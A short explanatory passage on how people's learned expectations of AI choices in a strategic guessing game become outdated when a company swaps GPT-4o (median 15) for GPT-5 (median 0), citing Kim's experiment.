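Even accurate expectations about an AI's choices can become outdated when a company replaces its model. In Kim's experiment, GPT-4o's median choice against other AIs was 15 and GPT-5's was 0. A person who had learned to expect 15 from each of seven AIs would choose about 9.5 and win. If those AIs were upgraded to GPT-5, the same choice would lose to all seven.
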